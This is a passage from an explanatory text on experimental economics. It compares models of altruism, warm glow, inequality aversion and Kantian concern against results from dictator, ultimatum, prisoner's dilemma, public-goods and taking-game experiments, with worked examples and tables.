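Fehr, Naef and Schmidt answered in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005) that the subjects were students of economics and business, who had chosen the field and learned in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. Among people from other backgrounds, they found a much weaker preference for efficiency. This is a serious objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain Charness and Rabin's results so easily. Most of their Barcelona subjects studied economics or business, while their Berkeley subjects came from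 a wider range of fields, yet 48 percent in Barcelona and 50 percent in Berkeley paid 25 units to raise someone else's payoff by 350.

Another objection is that subjects who seem to care about the total may only want to get as much money as possible out of the experimenter. Harrison and Johnson tested this, in a study that Engelmann and Strobel review, by sending unclaimed money to a charity. Dictators then passed less to other participants, as the objection predicts. But they also passed less at m = 1, where passing money doesn't change the amount left over, so this motive is at best part of the explanation.

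Cox and Sadiraj tested both halves of Charness and Rabin's formula by making improvements free. In one test the dictator's payoff was $15 and the poorest person's was $5 whatever she chose, and only the payoffs of the other two people varied:

| Payoffs of the other three people | Total, with the dictator's $15 | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| $5, $11, $11 | $42 | 15% |
| $5, $20, $20 | $60 | 70% |
| $5, $7, $38 | $65 | 15% |

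The formula predicts the $65 option, since nothing else in it changes. In the other test, the total was always $60 and the options differed in how much the poorest person got. Two of 32 dictators chose the option that paid the poorest person most, with payments of $9, $10 and $26. Twenty-eight chose payments of $8, $17 and $20, which gave the poorest person $1 less and the next poorest $7 more.

These results count against the formula more than against altruism in general. A dictator who maximized the sum of the logarithms of the other people's payoffs would rank the options by the product of those payoffs. For the three options in the table, the products are 605, 2,000 and 1,330, so she would pick the most popular one. In the other test, $8, $17 and $20 multiply to 2,720, and $9, $10 and $26 multiply to 2,340. The remaining option had a minimum of $5, which keeps its product at or below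 2,000, so she would again pick the most popular option. Charness and Rabin had noted that it would be more realistic to give every payoff some weight, with more for lower ones, but they used only the lowest payoff and the total for simplicity.

### The pleasure of giving

All of these models count only how much money people end up with. James Andreoni argued in 1989 and 1990 that donors also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called warm glow. A person who cares both about the recipient and about her own part in helping is an impure altruist. In logarithmic form her utility could be

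U = ln S + α ln R + w ln x,

where w is the strength of the warm glow. If the recipient has no other money, her best sacrifice is

(α + w)/(1 + α + w).

The dictator's giving depends only on the sum of α and w. A dictator with α = 1/3 and no warm glow gives 25 percent at every price, as does one with a warm glow of w = 1/3 and no interest in the stranger. Varying the price therefore cannot distinguish them.

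The way around this is to change how much of the recipient's money comes from the donor without changing the final payoffs she can reach. Slides for *Why Do People Give?* use an example with $50 in total. In one version, a foundation has already given $4 towards books for a child and the donor has $46. In another, the foundation has given $10 and the donor has $40. A pure altruist who wants $15 to go to the books gives $11 in the first case and $5 in the second. The foundation's extra $6 replaces $6 of hers, which economists call complete crowding out.

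Someone who gives only for the glow ignores the foundation's contribution. If she gives $11 out of $46, the logarithmic formula predicts that she will give the same fraction of $40, or $9.57. Her gift falls by $1.43 only because she has $6 less, so crowding out is 24 percent.

Experimenters have often found partial crowding out. In a dictator game that Bolton and Katok ran in 1998, moving $3 from the dictator to the recipient beforehand lowered the average gift by 86 cents, or 29 percent of the transfer. Such a small drop can make warm glow look more important than it was, because a pure altruist who would have given $1 can cut her gift by only $1, and someone who would have given nothing can't cut it at all.

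Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, identified another problem, which is that crowding out depends on how much the charity already has. A worked example shows why. Take an impure altruist with α = 0.4 and a weak glow, w = 0.05:

| Foundation's gift | Donor's money | Donor's gift before and after | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from $4 to $10 | Falls from $46 to $40 | $11.91, then $7.11 | 80% |
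| Rises from $28 to $34 | Falls from $46 to $40 | $4.31, then $3.07 | 21% |

When a charity has little, a donor gives mostly because it needs the money, and someone else's gift is a good substitute for her own. As the charity's funds grow, the need shrinks and she gives mostly for the warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself, which nobody else's gift can replace. The same person therefore looks like a fairly pure altruist in one experiment and a seeker of warm glow in another, so a single measurement fits many preferences.

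Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured crowding out at several levels of giving by others. It fell as others gave more, which supports impure altruism over pure altruism. But they reported in their 2014 working paper that warm glow was weak in their experiment and that altruism explained most of the giving. Their donors were helping a child in need, so the result may not carry over to gifts between anonymous students, where the recipient's need is less obvious and warm glow could matter more.

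### Strangers, friends and favours

Whatever the formula, a person's altruism weight may depend on who the other person is. *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (Leider, Möbius and colleagues, 2009) separates giving into three parts. Baseline altruism is what a person gives a random stranger. Directed altruism is the extra she gives friends because she cares about them more. The third part is what she gives because she expects to deal with the other person again.

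The researchers first mapped friendships among Harvard undergraduates. In two dormitories, 569 of the 806 students listed their ten best friends and earned a little money when a friend also listed them. Half a year later, 193 students each divided 50 tokens, at multipliers of 1/3, 1 and 3, with an unnamed student from their dormitory. Most then did the same with five named students, including a friend, a friend of a friend, and people further away in the network.

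Each student made every decision twice. In the secret version, both people learned only their total earnings, so a friend could not tell whether the student had been generous. In the revealed version, both learned which decision had counted. A friend's advantage over a stranger in the secret version measures directed altruism, and any further advantage in the revealed version measures the effect of expecting to meet again. Calculated from the average number of tokens passed, the sacrifices were:

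| Partner | m = 1/3, secret | m = 1/3, revealed | m = 1, secret | m = 1, revealed | m = 3, secret | m = 3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nameless student | 17% | 19% | 23% | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| Friend | 16% | 21% | 24% | 33% | 38% | 49% |
| Friend of a friend | 15% | 20% | 22% | 29% | 34% | 43% |
| Named student four steps away | 12% | 20% | 18% | 24% | 24% | 30% |

Leider and colleagues estimate that directed altruism increases giving by 52 percent at m = 3, and that the prospect of meeting again adds another 24 percent. The 52 percent is the estimated gap between gifts to a friend and gifts to a distant named student, as a percentage of the average gift to a nameless student. When giving was secret, friends got only about a tenth more than nameless students at m = 3, and no more at m = 1/3. Leider and colleagues call it curious that nameless students got more than friends of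 friends.

Revealing the decision raised gifts to almost everyone, but gifts to friends rose more than gifts to distant students only when giving was efficient. Friends who return each other's favours both gain only if each favour is worth more than it costs, such as one that costs $1 and is worth $3. If students had only wanted to look generous to their friends, they should have given friends extra at every multiplier. Students also gave more to friends with whom they shared many other friends, and these mutual friends might think badly of someone who failed to return a favour.

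The results for nameless partners matter most for the price of giving. Although these partners were passive, the average sacrifice doubled from 17 to 35 percent as m rose from 1/3 to 3. Rigdon and Levine's bingo version, with far fewer dictators, had found no such increase. The doubling came almost entirely from more people giving. The share who passed nothing fell from 64 percent at m = 1/3 to 46 percent at m = 1 and 28 percent at m = 3, while those who gave passed an average of 46, 43 and 48 percent of their tokens. None of the logarithmic models predicts this, because in them everyone with any altruism gives the same positive share at every price. Models with a threshold fit better, provided that people differ in their weights, because a higher m moves more people past the threshold.

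A separate game measured the weight more directly. Each of 776 students had $45 and named the most she would pay for a partner to receive $30. The computer then drew a random price up to $30, and if it was no higher than her limit, she paid that price and her partner got the money. She had no reason to understate her limit, because it did not affect the price. In the simplest model the limit is 30α, so the average of $9.52 for a nameless partner implies a baseline altruism weight of about 0.32. When the choice was secret, the average was $12.77 for a friend, or 0.43, and $7.09 for a student five steps away, or 0.24. A fifth of the students set a limit of zero for a nameless partner, so the 0.32 average combines students with no measurable altruism and others with much more.

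Baseline altruism also seems to be a fairly stable trait. Students who gave more to an anonymous partner also gave more to named ones about a week later. In the paying game, friends of the most altruistic students set limits more than $5 higher than friends of the most selfish students. They did so because altruistic students had more altruistic friends, who were generous to everyone, not because the friends were rewarding kindness.

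### Weights that depend on what people share

Friendship is one reason to put a higher weight on somebody. Wydick, Cassar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Commonalities Foster Altruistic Transfers?*, studied another, which is having something in common with a stranger. In their model, the donor's altruism weight depends on the characteristics that she and the recipient share. A simple way to write this is

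α = α₀ + θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + …,

where α₀ is her baseline altruism, each c is 1 if they share a particular characteristic and 0 if they don't, and each θ is the amount that the characteristic adds.

In India, South Africa and the United States, 1,712 adults could donate from $100 to two children, called Anika and William. The researchers randomly varied whether each child matched the donor in gender, country, religion, family size, favourite hobby, an affliction the donor had reported and, in India, caste. They also varied the child's family income and multiplied donations by two to five.

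Sharing characteristics with the child raised donations overall, most clearly in South Africa and India and less so in the United States. The effect appeared in rural areas but not in urban ones, and which characteristics mattered depended strongly on the culture. Women responded more than men to having something in common with the child, and men responded more to how poor the child was. So an altruism weight measured with one kind of recipient may not apply to another, even for the same donor at the same price of giving.

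### The models side by side

The table below shows the percentage sacrifice each model predicts when the recipient starts with nothing, using one set of parameter values per model. The last row shows the average sacrifices the Harvard students made in secret for an anonymous partner.

| Model | Utility | Example | m = 1/3 | m = 1 | m = 3 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely selfish | S | None needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | Most dictators give |
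| Fixed weight | S + αR | α = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Most gifts are neither nothing nor everything |
| Logarithmic | ln S + α ln R | α = 1/3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | Many people give nothing |
| Fehr and Schmidt | S, less a penalty for being ahead (β) or behind (γ) | β = 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 25% | People give when it leaves them behind |
| Bolton and Ockenfels | S, less a penalty for an unequal share | k = 20 | 0% | 25% | 16% | People split evenly, and care how others' money is divided |
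| Charness and Rabin | S, the total and the smaller payoff | λ = 0.8, δ = 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% | People pass up free increases in the total or the smallest payoff |
| Warm glow | ln S + α ln R + w ln x | α = w = 1/6 | 25% | 25% | 25% | Many people give nothing, and price alone cannot separate α from w |
| Harvard students, average | | | 17% | 23% | 35% | |

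## What does added altruism predict when the other players choose too?

A dictator can decide how much to give by consulting only her own preferences. When the other person also makes a choice, her payoff depends on what that person does, and her best decision may depend on it too. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide separately whether to help each other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. The first player's payoffs are:

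| | Other player helps | Other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | b − c | −c |
| She refuses | b | 0 |

Refusing saves a player c whatever the other player does. Two purely selfish players therefore both refuse and get nothing, although each would get b − c if both helped.

Now suppose that she values each unit of the other player's money at α units of her own. Adding α times the other player's payoff to each cell gives her utilities:

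| | Other player helps | Other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | (1 + α)(b − c) | αb − c |
| She refuses | b − αc | 0 |

If the other player refuses, helping changes her utility by αb − c. If the other player helps, the change is (1 + α)(b − c) − (b − αc), which also equals αb − c. So whatever the other player does, helping is her best choice exactly when α is greater than c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3 the threshold is one-third. Here are her utilities for a weight on each side of it:

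| Outcome | Selfish (α = 0) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Only she helps | −1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Only the other player helps | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player with α = 0.2 gets 0.4 more utility from refusing, and a player with α = 0.5 gets 0.5 more from helping. Two players with α = 0.5 both help, and each ends up with 2 units of money instead of none.

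This is the same condition as in a dictator game with a fixed weight, where the dictator gives if αm is above 1, because each player's help works like a separate gift with a multiplier of b/c. The Harvard students' average weight of 0.32 for a nameless partner is just below the threshold of one-third here, but some of them may still be above it. The model predicts that everyone above the threshold helps and everyone below it refuses, so the cooperation rate depends on how the weights are spread out.

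As long as the two players' weights multiply to less than 1, she ranks the four outcomes in the same order whether she cares about the other player's money or about the other player's utility, which may include some concern for her.

### When expectations start to matter

There is a single threshold because the other player's choice doesn't change how much a cooperator gives up or how much the other player gains from it. Many prisoner's dilemmas lack this property. In a common textbook version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so she needs an α above two-thirds. Cooperating with a refuser lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so an α above one-quarter is enough.

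A player with α = 0.5 would then help someone she expects to refuse, because that person gains a lot from her help, and take advantage of someone she expects to help.

Dislike of inequality has the reverse effect. In the game with c = 1 and b = 3, a player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences helps someone who helps if her β, the weight on being ahead, is above c/(b + c), or one-quarter. She never helps someone who refuses, because helping would lower her own payoff and put her behind. So she is more willing to help when she expects help, which economists call conditional cooperation.

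### From dictator games to cooperation

Andreoni and Miller used the utility functions they had fitted to dictator choices to predict cooperation in their 1993 prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which subjects played 200 rounds with randomly assigned partners. Given the payoffs and the chance of meeting a cooperator, the exact total-maximisers should strictly prefer to cooperate, the near-total-maximisers should be indifferent, and everyone else should defect. The predicted cooperation rate is 6.25 percent if none of the indifferent people cooperate and 22.4 percent if all of them do. The actual rate was 20 percent.

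That is better than the purely selfish prediction of zero. But the range is wide because one whole group is exactly indifferent about cooperating, and a slightly different estimate of that group's preferences would have moved the prediction to one end or the other. Reaching 20 percent would require about 85 percent of the indifferent people to cooperate. The model also predicts that some people almost always cooperate and most never do, which can't be tested with an average over everyone.

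In *Who cooperates in repeated games* (2013), the same subjects played a dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise, meaning that chance sometimes changed a player's move. Those who gave more as dictators cooperated more, but only in versions of the repeated game where cooperation was not an equilibrium. A selfish player will also cooperate if refusing would lose her the partner's help in later rounds, so altruism should show up mainly when selfish players have no reason to cooperate.

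Public-goods games allow a test at more prices. Each token a player keeps earns her 1 cent, and each token she puts into the shared account earns v cents for every member of the group, including her. Contributing a token therefore costs her 1 − v cents and gives each other member v cents, so the price of giving is (1 − v)/v. The price is 1 when v is 0.5 and one-third when v is 0.75.

Andreoni and Miller assumed that players care about the amount transferred per person, so the size of the group makes no difference to their prediction. A player who attached a weight of α to each other member's money would instead contribute when

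α > (1 − v) / ((n − 1)v),

where n is the number of people in the group. At v = 0.5 the threshold is one-third in a group of four, but one thirty-ninth in a group of forty, where almost anyone with a trace of altruism should contribute everything. The comparison covers only groups of four or five people, so it cannot show which assumption is better.

Results from nine published papers varied widely around the predicted curve. The curve fitted first-round contributions and the average over all rounds reasonably well. Last-round contributions were lower than predicted by roughly the same amount at every price.

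This is awkward for the altruism explanation because the last round, when no later round can reward a contribution, should be the closest to a dictator game. In the first round, a selfish player may contribute to encourage the others, and a confused player may contribute by mistake, so the good fit there could be partly luck. But the dictators whose choices produced the curve were also doing their task for the first time, so first-round players are closer to them in experience. Andreoni and Miller call the comparison only suggestive, and a fixed altruism weight doesn't explain why contributions fall from one round to the next.

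Some public-goods results don't fit selfishness or altruism. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey gave some players a return so high that contributing was the best choice even for a selfish person, but those players still did not always contribute. Either they made mistakes or they were willing to lose money to keep others from gaining.

### Why would an altruist refuse an offer?

In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder with a fixed weight who accepts an offer of x has a utility of

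x + α(10 − x),

and a responder who refuses has a utility of zero. With any positive α, accepting is better on both counts, because she gets money and so does the proposer. An altruist should accept even an offer of nothing.

A responder refuses $2 only if her α is below −0.25, meaning she would give up 25 cents to take a dollar from the proposer. She refuses $3 only if her α is below −0.43. Real responders often refuse offers like these, so under a model with one weight they must be spiteful.

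*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) discusses a 2014 experiment by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues, in which the responders most likely to insist on a high minimum offer had given either nothing or half in a dictator game. Those who gave half seem to need a positive weight on the other player's payoff as dictators and a negative weight as responders.

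Fehr and Schmidt's model can handle this combination. A responder refuses $2 out of $10 if her γ, the weight on being behind, is above one-third, and she can also dislike being ahead enough to split money evenly as a dictator. But none of Charness and Rabin's subjects preferred nothing for both people to 200 for themselves and 800 for the other, which counts against this explanation. An ultimatum responder facing a 20 percent offer chooses between the same two outcomes. The main difference is that another person has picked the unequal split, so the responder may be reacting to that person and not just to the amounts.

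Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth saw something similar in 1989, in a bargaining game where the money shrank with each round of delay. Some players rejected an offer and then proposed a division that gave both players less than the rejected offer.

### A weight that depends on who the other person is

David Levine (1998) kept the altruism weight but made it depend on the other person's character:

α = (α₁ + ωα₂) / (1 + ω).

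Here α₁ is the player's own altruism, and α₂ is how altruistic she believes the other person to be. Both lie between −1 and 1, where negative values mean spite. The parameter ω, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly she responds to the other person's character. When ω = 0, her weight is fixed again.

If a woman with α₁ = 0.4 and ω = 1 thinks a stranger is as altruistic as she is, her weight on the stranger's money is 0.4. As a dictator with a multiplier of 3, she gives away everything, since each dollar she passes is worth $1.20 to her. Later, as a responder, she is offered $1 out of $10. She concludes that the proposer is spiteful, with an α₂ of −0.8, and her weight on the proposer's money is −0.2. Accepting would give her a utility of 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8, so she refuses. The offer affects her utility through both the money and what she learns about the proposer.

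This explains how one person can be generous in one game and refuse money in another, but only if the numbers are fairly extreme. With ω = 0.5, the same woman's weight can never fall below about −0.07, so she accepts the $1 whatever she thinks of the proposer. With ω = 1, she refuses $2 only if she believes that the proposer's altruism is below −0.9. A low offer is weak evidence of so much spite, because a merely selfish proposer who expected her to accept would make it too. In practice, most refusals in this model have to come from people who had little goodwill to begin with.

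Levine's formula, like a fixed weight below 1, predicts no giving in an ordinary dictator game, because the weight it produces is an average of two numbers that are at most 1 and so cannot exceed 1. With a curved utility function, the model could predict giving.

In models of reciprocity, players judge the other person's action instead of their character. In Matthew Rabin's version (1993), a player compares what the other person did for her with what that person could have done. She wants to help people who have treated her kindly and hurt people who have treated her unkindly. Çelen and colleagues (2017) found that responders were more likely to refuse offers lower than the ones they would have made as proposers, and interpreted this as reciprocity. But reciprocity doesn't explain dictator giving, because the recipient has done nothing to reward or punish. A model that covers both games also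 needs some altruism.

### What if everyone did the same?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) proposed a different kind of concern, which they based on Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. The player asks what she would get if the other person made the same choice as she does. Her utility is

U = (1 − κ) × (her actual payoff) + κ × (her payoff if the other person acted as she does),

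where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the hypothetical question. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish.

In the prisoner's dilemma where helping costs c and gives the other player b, she would get nothing if both players refused and b − c if both helped. Helping therefore lowers the first part of the formula by (1 − κ)c and raises the second by κ(b − c), so she helps if κ is above c/b. This is the same condition as for altruism, although she doesn't value the other player's money at all.

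Dictator games don't separate the two motives well either. Suppose the roles are assigned by chance, the price of giving is 1 and the value of money is logarithmic. A player with this Kantian concern then gives away a share κ/(1 + κ) of the money, and an altruist gives α/(1 + α). These formulas have the same form, so nobody could tell from the gifts which motive a player had.

Kantian morality and altruism lead to different choices when the benefit of helping depends on the other player's choice. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Kantian cooperates with a cooperator if κ is above one-half and with a defector if κ is above one-third. The thresholds for altruism were two-thirds and one-quarter. With enough games of this type, an experimenter can estimate the two weights separately.

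A Kantian concern alone does not explain why responders refuse positive offers in the ultimatum game. Refusing costs the responder money, and it is no better as a rule that everyone follows. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore combined the Kantian concern with Fehr and Schmidt's weights on having less or more than the other player. They proved that, in this model, a player who is not completely Kantian refuses some positive offers if and only if she dislikes having less. They call this dislike spite because a responder who gets less than half always has less than the proposer, so disliking the gap amounts to putting a negative weight on the proposer's money.

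Kantian concern does affect how much she refuses. If the value of money is not curved, and her own offer would be at least as high as the lowest one she accepts, she turns down any offer below a share of

γ / (1 − κ + 2γ).

With γ = 0.14, this is 11 percent when κ is zero and 13 percent when κ is 0.22. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that morality amplifies spite, and they cite studies in which people who score higher on measures of morality or rule-following also insist on higher offers.

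The amplification arises because the weight κ reduces the importance of her actual money but not of her dislike of being behind, so the money she loses by refusing counts for less against that dislike. If κ reduced both in the same proportion, it would cancel out, and she would refuse offers below γ/(1 + 2γ) however Kantian she was. The prediction that a strong Kantian will not refuse an offer as good as her own is more robust, because if everyone offered what she does and refused such offers, all offers would fail. This prediction gives another explanation of what Çelen and colleagues found.

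### Estimating the motives separately

Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) collected the data for such estimates from 136 people, mostly students, at Tilburg University. Each person chose in both roles in six prisoner's dilemmas with one player moving first, six trust games and six small ultimatum games. In the ultimatum games, the proposer could split 100 points evenly or pick an unequal division, ranging from 60–40 to 85–15. If the responder refused the unequal division, both got 10 points. A model with both Kantian concern and concern about the other person's payoff explained the choices better than a model with only one.

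Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe re-estimated the model for 96 of these people, leaving out those whose individual estimates were extreme. For the group as a whole, γ was 0.14, β was about zero and κ was 0.22. They also sorted people into three types and used each type's weights to predict its behaviour in an ordinary dictator game and an ultimatum game:

| | Share of people | Behind (γ) | Ahead (β) | Kantian (κ) | Predicted dictator gift | Predicted lowest offer accepted |
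|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1.4% |
| Mainly Kantian | 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| Spiteful | 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3.1% |

(The paper describes the first type as spiteful when ahead, but a positive β in its formula means that a person dislikes being ahead, which is why this type gives so much.)

The types resemble what Brañas-Garza and colleagues found, where one group gives generously, another gives nothing, and both refuse some offers. The evidence that generous people refuse offers is weak, though, because their γ of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.08 and could easily be zero.

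The predicted refusal thresholds are also far too low. Out of $10, the spiteful type would refuse only offers below about 31 cents, while Brañas-Garza's subjects on average wanted at least a third of the money. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat their predictions as qualitative. They point out that van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects rarely refused anything, with 81 percent accepting even 15 points out of 100, and that people act more kindly when they don't yet know which role they will have. Their logarithmic value of money also lowers the threshold, because it makes the first few cents extremely valuable. Without it, the average weights would imply refusing offers below 13 percent, as calculated above, although the weights would also be somewhat different in a model without the logarithm.

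A κ of 0.22 may partly reflect a mistaken belief rather than a moral concern. The Kantian formula equals the expected payoff of a selfish player who believes the other person will, with probability κ, do whatever she does. Many people overestimate how similar others are to themselves, and some may feel that their own choice makes others more likely to choose the same. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked their subjects what they expected others to do, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

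### Cooperation and beliefs in 125 countries

When help works only if both people provide it, even a simple altruist's choice depends on what they expect the other person to do. Falk, Boneva and colleagues (2026) ran such a game with 101,123 people in 125 countries for *Homo cooperans*, published in *Science*. Each person was to be paired with a stranger from the same country and chose between $100 and $70 for themselves, or the local equivalent. If both chose $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming.

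A person who cooperates always gives up $30, but her choice matters only if the other person cooperates too. Suppose that she values a dollar for the climate at α dollars of her own and puts the probability that the other person cooperates at p. She should cooperate if 400αp is above 30, or

αp > 0.075.

Across the world, 69 percent of people cooperated. They expected only 47 percent of their compatriots to do so, according to SAFE's *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026), a summary from the research institute where one of the researchers works. A person needs an α of at least 0.16 to cooperate if p = 0.47, but only 0.11 if p = 0.69. Someone with an α of 0.13 who expects 47 percent to cooperate would keep the $100, but she would cooperate if she knew the true share.

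People were more likely to cooperate if they expected more cooperation from others, thought their compatriots should try to fight global warming, or were more patient or more altruistic. According to its replication instructions, the team measured altruism with a hypothetical question about how much of an unexpected $1,600 a person would donate. The question about beliefs came after the choice, so some people who had taken the $100 may have justified it by saying that others would do the same. To address this, the researchers told a random half of the sample, before the choice, that others shared their concern. This raised expectations and modestly raised cooperation. Beliefs therefore affect the choice, but correcting them does not lead most refusers to cooperate.

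Most participants had a real but very small chance of being paid. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, reports that real payments were possible in 114 of the 125 countries and that the choice was hypothetical in the other 11. The researchers drew one of the 114 countries at random and carried out the choices of 10 percent of its participants. A participant in one of these countries therefore had about one chance in 1,140 of being paid, so cooperating cost her less than 3 cents on average.

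Participants also told their choice to an interviewer, by telephone or face to face, after a series of questions about climate change. All of this probably makes people look more generous than they would be if the $30 were certain and nobody were listening. Giving is also cheaper in this game than in most dictator games. If 69 percent of others cooperate, providing a dollar for the climate costs about 11 cents. The gap between this 69 percent and the 20 percent in Andreoni and Miller's prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't measure how much more altruistic people around the world are than their students.

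The differences between countries seem more informative than the overall level of cooperation. Andre and colleagues found that countries with more cooperation in the game had more blood donations and higher COVID-19 vaccination rates. These countries also cooperated more in two earlier cross-country experiments, but cooperation in the game was unrelated to a country index based on a meta-analysis of many different experiments.

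Cooperation ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to 91 or 92 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. A person who correctly estimated how many of her compatriots would cooperate would need an α of at least 0.27 to cooperate in Egypt, but only about 0.08 in Sweden. Someone with an α of 0.2 would keep the money in Egypt and give it up in Sweden, so part of the gap between countries may come from what people expect of each other rather than how much they care.

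## What can a fixed concern for others not explain?

When someone cares only about payoffs, her own or other people's, offering her another option should not change how she ranks the existing ones. For example, if she prefers $9 for herself and $6 for a stranger to $10 for herself and $5 for the stranger, she should still prefer the first when she is also offered an option she does not want. This is true in every model based on final payoffs, whatever weights the model gives them. Yet in several experiments, giving changed a great deal even though the available payoffs barely changed.

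### Adding an option to take

List tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Every student got $5, and each dictator got another $5, which she could share with a recipient in steps of 50 cents. Some dictators could also take $1 of the recipient's own $5, and others could take as much as all $5. A last group could also take up to $5, but both players had earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

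| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Recipient's average payoff | Share of the available money she passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 | 27% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 | 22% |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 | 25% |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 | 40% |

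(The last two columns follow from the averages. A dictator who could give or take $5 controlled $10 in all.)

The option to take $1 shows the logical problem most clearly. A dictator who gives $1 when she could give nothing prefers giving $1 to giving nothing. If her preferences are fixed, she might conceivably take $1 once that is allowed, but she has no reason to switch from giving $1 to giving nothing. The CES functions that Andreoni and Miller fitted rule out taking as well, because someone willing to give up a dollar to raise the recipient from $5 to $6 cannot also want to take a dollar and leave the recipient with $4.

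Each student took part in only one version, so the evidence comes from comparing groups. When students could only give, 29 percent gave nothing. When they could also take $1, the selfish ones should have taken it, and the share choosing exactly zero should have fallen. List's averages imply that between 9 and 15 of the 46 dictators took the dollar, which leaves 33 to 46 percent at zero. The first group is too small for a precise comparison of the shares choosing zero, but the drop in givers from 71 to 35 percent is statistically significant.

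List's explanation is that dictators infer a norm from the options they are given. If the dictator can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish choice. If she can also take, keeping everything is a moderate choice, and she can show that she isn't entirely selfish without giving anything away. The last column of the table fits this explanation. When the money was unearned, recipients' average payoffs ranged from $2.52 to $6.33, but the share of the available money that dictators passed up stayed between 22 and 27 percent.

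Nicholas Bardsley had run a similar experiment earlier, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (Bardsley, 2008) considers two explanations. People may judge an option by comparing it with the others on offer, or giving may be an artefact, a response to what the experiment seems to ask for. Bardsley thinks the data favour the artefact explanation. The two are hard to tell apart, since a subject looking for clues about what to do would also look at the options.

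Other teams have found the same drop. In an experiment that Alexander Cappelen and colleagues published in 2013, the share of givers fell from 74 to 34 percent. *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) reports a fall from 64 to 42 percent among students in Brno (p = 0.057). The share of the available money passed up was less steady in Brno, rising from 16 to 25 percent, so List's pattern may not hold generally.

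Engel's meta-study reported that an option to take made no significant difference to giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this result to how Engel had coded the option. In their replication, the option reduced giving substantially and significantly. Grech and colleagues, who also corrected the standard errors, estimated a reduction of about 6.5 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One difficulty may be that the variable records whether the dictator "may take rather than give", which could describe two designs with opposite effects.

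### When the whole game is about taking

Flage's meta-analysis compares ordinary dictator games with taking games, in which the recipient starts with the money but the possible final payoffs are the same. It covers 7,262 decisions from 39 experiments and excludes experiments that only added an option to take. Dictators left recipients 35.5 percent of the money in the taking games, compared with 27.5 percent in the ordinary games.

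The result held up in Flage's checks for publication bias. Many individual studies found no clear difference, and three found that recipients did worse, as expected for an effect this small. The gap was larger when players had earned the money and when the recipient was a charity.

Dictators give less when they also have the option to take, and recipients end up with more in a taking game than in a giving game. Both results make sense if people think that taking is worse than failing to give. A dictator who declines an option to take can feel decent while giving nothing. In a taking game, the recipient starts with the money, so the dictator can get money only by taking it. Flage describes an experiment by Oleg Korenok and colleagues in which most dictators chose a giving game over a taking game with the same payoffs, and were willing to give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

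Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is another explanation. A dictator who starts with the money loses what she gives, while a dictator in a taking game only forgoes a gain. Both explanations predict a bigger gap when players have earned the money, so the meta-analysis does not distinguish between them.

Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha (2017), in *Gender differences in the giving and taking variants of the dictator game*, found that men and women reacted in opposite ways when the game was about taking instead of giving. Men left recipients less of the £10 (£1.00 instead of £2.12), and women left more (£3.26 instead of £2.01). The average across all 140 dictators was almost the same in both games, at £2.07 for giving and £2.13 for taking. But a 2023 replication found no such difference between the sexes, according to FORRT's entry on the study, so it is probably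 best not to rely on the 2017 result.

### Paying to leave quietly

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) asked 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10 with another student, who would later read the instructions and learn what the dictator had done. After the dictators wrote down their gifts, the experimenters unexpectedly offered them the option to take $9 and leave, in which case the other student would get nothing and never hear about the game.

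Nobody who cares only about payoffs should accept $9 to keep the other student from knowing about the game. A selfish dictator can keep $10, and one who cares about the other student can keep $9 and give $1, which is better for the student and no worse for the dictator. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators (28 percent) accepted. Two of them had planned to keep everything, so they paid $1 only to stop the other student from knowing.

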